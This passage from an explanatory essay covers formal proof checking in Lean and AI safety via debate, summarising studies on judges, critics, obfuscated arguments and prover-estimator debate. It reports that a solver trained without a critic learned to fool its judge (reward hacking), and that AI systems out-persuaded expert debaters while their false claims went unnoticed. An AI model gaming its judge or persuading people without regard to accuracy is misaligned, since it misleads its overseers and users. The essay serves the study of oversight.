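The proof about con-leche also addresses the possibility that Lean's rules are themselves inconsistent, in which case several kernels could all implement them perfectly and still accept a false theorem. Con-leche's rules could allow a false theorem only if set theory itself were inconsistent, which would be a problem for most of mathematics. Somebody still has to check the correctness proof and run the program on a computer that works properly. These few conditions are the same for every theorem, whereas each informal proof has to be checked for its own mistakes.

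The files can also be dangerous, because Lean is a general-purpose programming language and a project can run code while it compiles. cr.yp.to's *Verifying leangoppa* (2023) warned that malicious code could spoil the verification or destroy the user's files. The Xena blogger therefore isolated Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem from the rest of his computer before he tried to compile its 13 million lines. (His computer then ran out of memory, and he declined to vouch for the proof until Anthropic lent him a larger machine.) For the Riemann Hypothesis, the checkers worked on an exported copy that contained only the proof as data and could not run anything.

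### New results and credit

In August 2026 OpenAI released ten mathematical results with Lean proofs, and a dispute over credit followed. Lean's kernel can't help settle such a dispute, because it accepts any valid proof, including one copied from an old paper, and the file doesn't show where the ideas came from.

A formal library makes it easier to check whether a result is new to that library. Another Lean user, Brian Nugent, looked at Meta's translation of a textbook on algebraic geometry and reported that the proved parts were exactly those already in Mathlib. But most published mathematics isn't in Mathlib, so a result that is missing from the library may still be decades old. Someone has to search the literature to find out, as with the Erdős problems.

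Even when the result is new, people may disagree about who deserves credit. A proof checker can't settle that kind of dispute, though emails and witnesses could. In September, the day OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University published papers on the breakdown of certain fluid equations. Hindustan Times reports that Buckmaster accused an OpenAI researcher, Sébastien Bubeck, of pressing him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked at Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations false.

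### Outside mathematics

The same kernel can check claims about software. A test runs a program on a few inputs, while a proof can cover every possible input. Writing such a proof requires an exact specification of what the program should do.

Specifications can go wrong in the same way as mathematical statements. If the specification of a sorting function requires only that the output be in increasing order, a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. Even then, it leaves out how long the function may take and, if the items are names, whether the customer wanted them sorted by surname.

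Formal checks therefore work best where an exact specification already exists. Succinct's *Formal Verification of SP1 Hypercube* reports that the company and its partner Nethermind verified the core parts of a virtual machine against the official description of RISC-V, a standard set of processor instructions.

Cryptography is also well suited to this, because its algorithms have mathematical definitions. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) used tools to translate cryptographic code from the programming language Rust into Lean, then had two AI systems prove that it met formal specifications. The kernel checked every proof, so a mistake by the AI systems could not make an invalid proof pass. The kernel doesn't check whether the translated code behaves like the original, or whether the specifications state the right requirements.

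Sometimes a program can generate the specifications as well. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* describes an experiment in which AI models translated statements from *Logical Foundations*, a textbook on programming and logic. The models produced verified translations of 97% of the 1,276 statements without help. The company estimates that the whole task would have taken people almost three years. A program could work out what each translation had to satisfy because the textbook's statements were already in a formal language, which allowed it to compare the two versions. Meta's textbooks were in ordinary language, so there was nothing exact to compare the translations with.

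Most judgements that people want from AI systems have no such specification. Lean could prove that a forecaster's probabilities add up to 100%, but not that a 60% chance of a rate cut is the right figure. It could prove from a railway timetable that the last train leaves at 23:40, but the timetable would be an assumption in the proof, and the kernel can't check whether the railway has since changed it. To formalise the tenant's letter about her broken boiler, someone would have to write down exactly when a fault entitles a tenant to leave, which may be what she and her landlord disagree about.

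## Debates before a judge who knows less

The tenant and her landlord could take their disagreement about the boiler to court. The judge wouldn't need to know much about boilers, because each side would have a reason to point out what is wrong with the other's argument. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a similar procedure for AI systems, meant for questions too hard for people to judge from the answer alone. Two systems each give an answer, then take turns making short statements. A person decides which gave more true and useful information, and training rewards the winner.

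"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which two systems debate where someone should go on holiday. One says Alaska and the other says Bali. The system arguing for Alaska objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the other replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If neither has anything to add, the choice depends on how long the express service takes. The judge can look that up, and doesn't have to compare everything about the two places.

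### Settling one step

Suppose a system claims that 1,024 invoices add up to £500,000. The true total is £499,100, because the system has counted one £100 invoice as £1,000. Checking the claim directly would mean reading every invoice.

In a debate, the system also has to state the totals of the two halves, say £260,000 and £240,000. These must add up to £500,000, so if the overall total is wrong, at least one half is wrong too. The challenger picks the first half, which really comes to £259,100. The system then splits those 512 invoices into two groups of 256, and the challenger again picks the group with the wrong total. After ten rounds a single invoice is left, and the judge can see that it is for £100 rather than the £1,000 the system claimed.

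The judge has done ten additions and read one invoice. A million invoices would take only twenty rounds. If the original total had been right, the system could have given correct subtotals in every round, and the last invoice would have matched the system's figure whichever halves the challenger chose.

Irving and colleagues use this method to count prime numbers. They also prove that if both sides play perfectly, a judge with limited computing time can settle any problem that a computer with limited memory could solve, however long it took. They call this an analogy and don't expect real systems to achieve it.

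The method assumes that the challenger can find the error. A challenger that guessed at every split would have a one in 1,024 chance of reaching the wrong invoice, the same chance as a judge checking one invoice at random. The method also assumes that the judge can settle the final step. If the judge misreads one invoice in ten, the debate will give the wrong result one time in ten, however well both sides argue. The judge must also see the real invoice. Irving and colleagues point out that nobody can usefully debate how a coin landed if the coin stays hidden.

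Unlike a sum, an argument in ordinary language doesn't always split into easier steps. The tenant and landlord may agree on every fact about the boiler and still disagree about whether the fault is serious enough to end the lease. The last step of their debate would then be as hard as the original question.

Irving and colleagues' central claim is that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Whether debate favours the truth in practice depends on this claim, which they treat as something to test. In their small experiment, two systems revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to a program that had to identify the digit. With six pixels, debate raised the program's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

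### Two debaters or one adviser

The first large tests with language models used reading comprehension. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, gave GPT-4-Turbo science-fiction stories and questions with two possible answers. The judges couldn't read the stories. In debates, two copies of the model argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and a program marked which of their quotations came from the story. In the alternative, called consultancy, one copy argued for a single answer and the judge could question it.

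| What the judge had | Human judges: accuracy | Likelihood ratio of their verdict | AI judges: accuracy | Likelihood ratio of their verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question only | 60% | 1.5 | 48% | 0.9 |
| One adviser | 78% | 3.5 | 54% | 1.2 |
| A debate | 88% | 7.3 | 76% | 3.2 |

The ratios assume that a judge is equally accurate whichever of the two answers is right. Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one most likely to convince a judge. This raised the judges' accuracy in debates and lowered it in consultancy.

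The hidden story gave debate an advantage that it wouldn't have on every question, because a debater with the right answer could often win by finding the right passage, and the judge could trust the quotation. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) therefore tested nine tasks, most of them without a hidden text, including mathematics, logic and science questions. The judges were AI models, most of them weaker than the debaters. Debate beat consultancy on every task. But when there was no hidden text, judges who saw a debate did little or no better than judges who answered the question on their own.

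Consultancy was also an easy baseline to beat, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. They assigned the adviser the wrong answer half of the time, so a judge who always believed it would be right 50% of the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes the same condition in the other early experiments and compares consultancy to ordinary use, in which a person decides whether to accept one model's answer. An ordinary adviser usually argues for the answer it has arrived at. If that answer is right 80% of the time, a user who always accepts it will also be right 80% of the time.

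When Kenton and colleagues let the adviser choose its own answer, the judges found right and wrong answers equally convincing, so their agreement had a likelihood ratio of about 1. When an opponent argued against the chosen answer, the judges rejected right answers slightly more often and wrong answers much more often. This is better evidence for debate than the comparison with an adviser that has to defend a random answer.

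### Results with stronger models

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used this fairer comparison on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution and argued for it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the debates, a critic agreed or disagreed before the judge decided. The table shows how much debate changed the judge's macro-F1 score, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

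| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change compared with one adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points (not significant) |

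In the three successful pairs, the judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and right ones about as often. For a judge that had approved 90% of right solutions and 30% of wrong ones, an improvement of that size would raise the likelihood ratio from 3 to about 4.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps if the critic is better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checks the critic's objections. In the two pairs where debate didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less of its own checking once it could read a critic's opinion. Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the experiment can't show which matters more.

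In Elasky and colleagues' debates, removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, and nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first response. In the invoice example, by contrast, the judge needs all ten rounds. Elasky and colleagues' debates didn't narrow the dispute step by step, so they don't test that method.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. About half of the participants started with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after people read a debate. With a single adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

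The gain from debate was statistically significant but less impressive than it looks. If people had abandoned their first answers and guessed, their accuracy would have risen from 41% to 50%. The group seems, from the percentages, to have had 92 people. If so, the 57.6% accuracy has a margin of error of about ten percentage points and isn't clearly better than guessing. Even if 57.6% is correct, a verdict that accurate has a likelihood ratio of only 1.4.

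Confident verdicts were better evidence. When Carro and colleagues combined this group with another that had also read debates, 61% of all verdicts were right, compared with 74% of those with a stated confidence of at least 75 out of 100. A vote that combined several people's verdicts, with more weight for the confident ones, was right 65% of the time. Letting the participants discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy.

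The AI judges had mixed results on the same questions:

| AI judge | Accuracy before the debate | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. Most of these judges already knew most of the answers, so they had little to learn from the debate, and a skilled advocate for the wrong answer could mislead them. These results are weak evidence about judges who start out ignorant.

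A less adversarial format may suit weak judges better than debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two advisers worked through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the advisers, the format beat debate by 6.3% on average for the weakest judges but did about 3% to 4% worse for stronger ones.

All these experiments used questions with known answers, because otherwise nobody could have scored the judges. Anyone who uses debate to assess a claim that can't be checked has to assume that the results also apply to such claims.

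### Training with a critic

Debate was originally a method for training AI systems, but until recently most experiments tested it only on finished models. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the share of votes in favour was the solver's reward. In the debate version, the model also learned to act as a critic, whose reward was the share of votes against the solution.

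Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts remained reliable for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. That peak was only slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% without a critic. Training with an answer key reached 77.3%. The stability matters more than the higher peak, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

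This worked only after the researchers limited how much the critic could write. In early runs without a limit, the critic's responses grew longer and it soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long criticism. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but also kept the critic from explaining complicated objections properly.

### Flaws that neither side can find

The challenger in the invoice example always knows which half is wrong, but sometimes a challenger knows that a claim is false and can't find the false part. This came up in experiments with debate, and Barnes described it in 2020 as the obfuscated arguments problem.

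For example, suppose a system claims that 8,051 is prime, when it is actually 83 × 97. The system could say that the number has no factor from 2 to 50, none from 51 to 100, and so on. The challenger can easily find 83 and name the second range as the false one. But no known method finds the factors of a product of two very large primes in a reasonable time, even though a quick test shows that the number isn't prime. Both systems then know that at least one range contains a factor, but neither knows which, so the challenger has to guess.

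Long arguments in ordinary language can have the same weakness. Suppose a report that a bridge is safe relies on 100 judgements, each with an independent 99% chance of being right. The chance that all of them are right is 37%. But a challenger who has to name one faulty judgement, and can't tell faulty judgements from sound ones, will pick a sound one 99% of the time, and the judge will then side with the report.

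One solution is to require the whole argument in advance, in enough detail for a person to check any part of it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) proved in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that an honest system can then always win with a feasible amount of computation. However, this loses the main advantage of the invoice method, which is that nobody has to write out the undisputed parts.

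### Probabilities instead of accusations

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the step-by-step method but change the challenger's task. One system, the prover, still splits its claim into parts, and the other, the estimator, gives each part a probability instead of naming a false one. The prover then picks a part and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate moves to that part. A human judges the last step.

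Apart from a factor that makes later rounds count more, the prover's reward for each such challenge is

reward = direction × (outcome − estimator's probability)

The direction is 1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". At the last step, the outcome is 1 for true and 0 for false. Before that, the outcome comes from the estimator's own probabilities for the next set of parts, so the prover gains if those probabilities are inconsistent with the earlier ones.

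Suppose exactly one of 100 parts is false and neither system can tell which. The estimator can say just that. It gives each part a 99% chance of being true, and the claim that all 100 are true a 0% chance. If the prover picks a part and says that 99% is too low, it gains 0.01 if the part is true and loses 0.99 if it is false. Its average reward is

0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0

Saying "too high" also earns zero on average. The prover can't gain from an error it can't locate, and the estimator doesn't have to locate the error.

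The drawback is that an estimator could raise the same doubt about a true argument with 100 essential steps. The protocol can't tell the two apart and rejects both. It therefore guarantees success only for arguments that are stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts cause only small doubts about the conclusion. If each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then

probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

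A lower ρ means a more stable argument. For the argument with 100 essential steps, ρ is 100, because a 1% doubt about each step can be enough to make the conclusion certainly false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with a claim that most studies support a drug. If 60 of 90 studies support it, a quarter of those 60 would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4.

In a debate between a prover and an estimator, a truthful prover provably earns at least a certain average reward against any estimator, if its argument is stable and it can answer every question about the argument's parts. It is also provable that for any dishonest prover, some estimator can keep the prover's average reward low without needing much more computing power. If training finds the best strategies for both systems, the prover will therefore answer almost all questions correctly.

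These guarantees have practical limits. The bound on the estimator's computation grows eightfold with each extra part in a split, reaching a factor of 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten, so splits must generally have few parts. The reward guaranteed to a truthful prover also shrinks with every level of the argument. With ρ at 4 and five levels, it is 1/4,096 of the largest reward available in the final round, so small that noise in real training could easily hide it. The theorem also assumes that the final human judgement is right.

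An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because its definition of stability used the wrong kind of probability. The last three of the paper's current authors found and corrected the error.

### Persuasive and accurate

If judges reward whatever persuades them, debate may train systems to persuade. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how persuasive current systems already are. In four experiments with 6,923 people, AI systems and human persuaders held text conversations, mostly about British policy. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the questions and were paid to prepare. They moved people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more.

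Coaching the debaters with the AI system that had beaten them narrowed the AI's lead but didn't eliminate it. The lead disappeared when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, which also cut the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation from about 37 to 12. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People hardly noticed false claims. The share of claims that were false had a correlation of only 0.05 with people's sense that the other side had lied or made things up.

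The AI's effect had faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 in a follow-up five to ten months later. But a judge in a debate decides immediately, so the fading offers little protection.

The AI system had no opponent in these conversations, so they are closer to consultancy than to debate. Policy questions like these have no verified answers, so it's impossible to tell whether people moved towards the truth. Still, the conversations show that being convinced by a single AI system is weak evidence that its claims are accurate.

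In a debate, both sides can make many claims, and the result depends on whether this helps the truthful side more. Khan and colleagues found that the truthful side gained more from persuasive skill, but their judges could rely on verified quotations and their debaters had strict word limits. The long criticisms in the Gemini training runs are an example of the opposite. The invoice method has a better defence because the challenger picks one claim and the debate stays on it. Making 37 claims therefore only gives the challenger more to choose from. The free-form debates in most experiments have no such rule.

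### Evidence or explanation

Even a good debate depends on whether the judge looks at the evidence it ends with. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) studied whether people look at the evidence when there is no debate. They showed 208 people claims from professional fact-checking sites, along with an AI system's verdict and its degree of certainty. Some participants also got a written explanation of the verdict or of the system's uncertainty. All of them could open the two documents the verdict was based on, and then decided whether to use the verdict or do more research.

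People most often named the documents as the most useful source, whether the AI system was right or wrong and whether or not they had an explanation. They used the documents less when they had an explanation, but went back to them when it seemed inadequate or flawed. People who trusted the system more tended to rely on its explanations, and those who trusted it less relied on the documents. So a reader has no obvious reason to open the documents when an explanation is wrong but seems adequate.

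The design made checking unusually easy because the documents were short enough for the task and one click away. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the sources were links to other websites, and people opened at least one only 22% to 28% of the time. In their own study, Warren and colleagues left out the names of the sources, and participants tried to guess from the text how reliable they were. A judge in a debate would face the same problem if two AI systems quoted real documents that contradicted each other.
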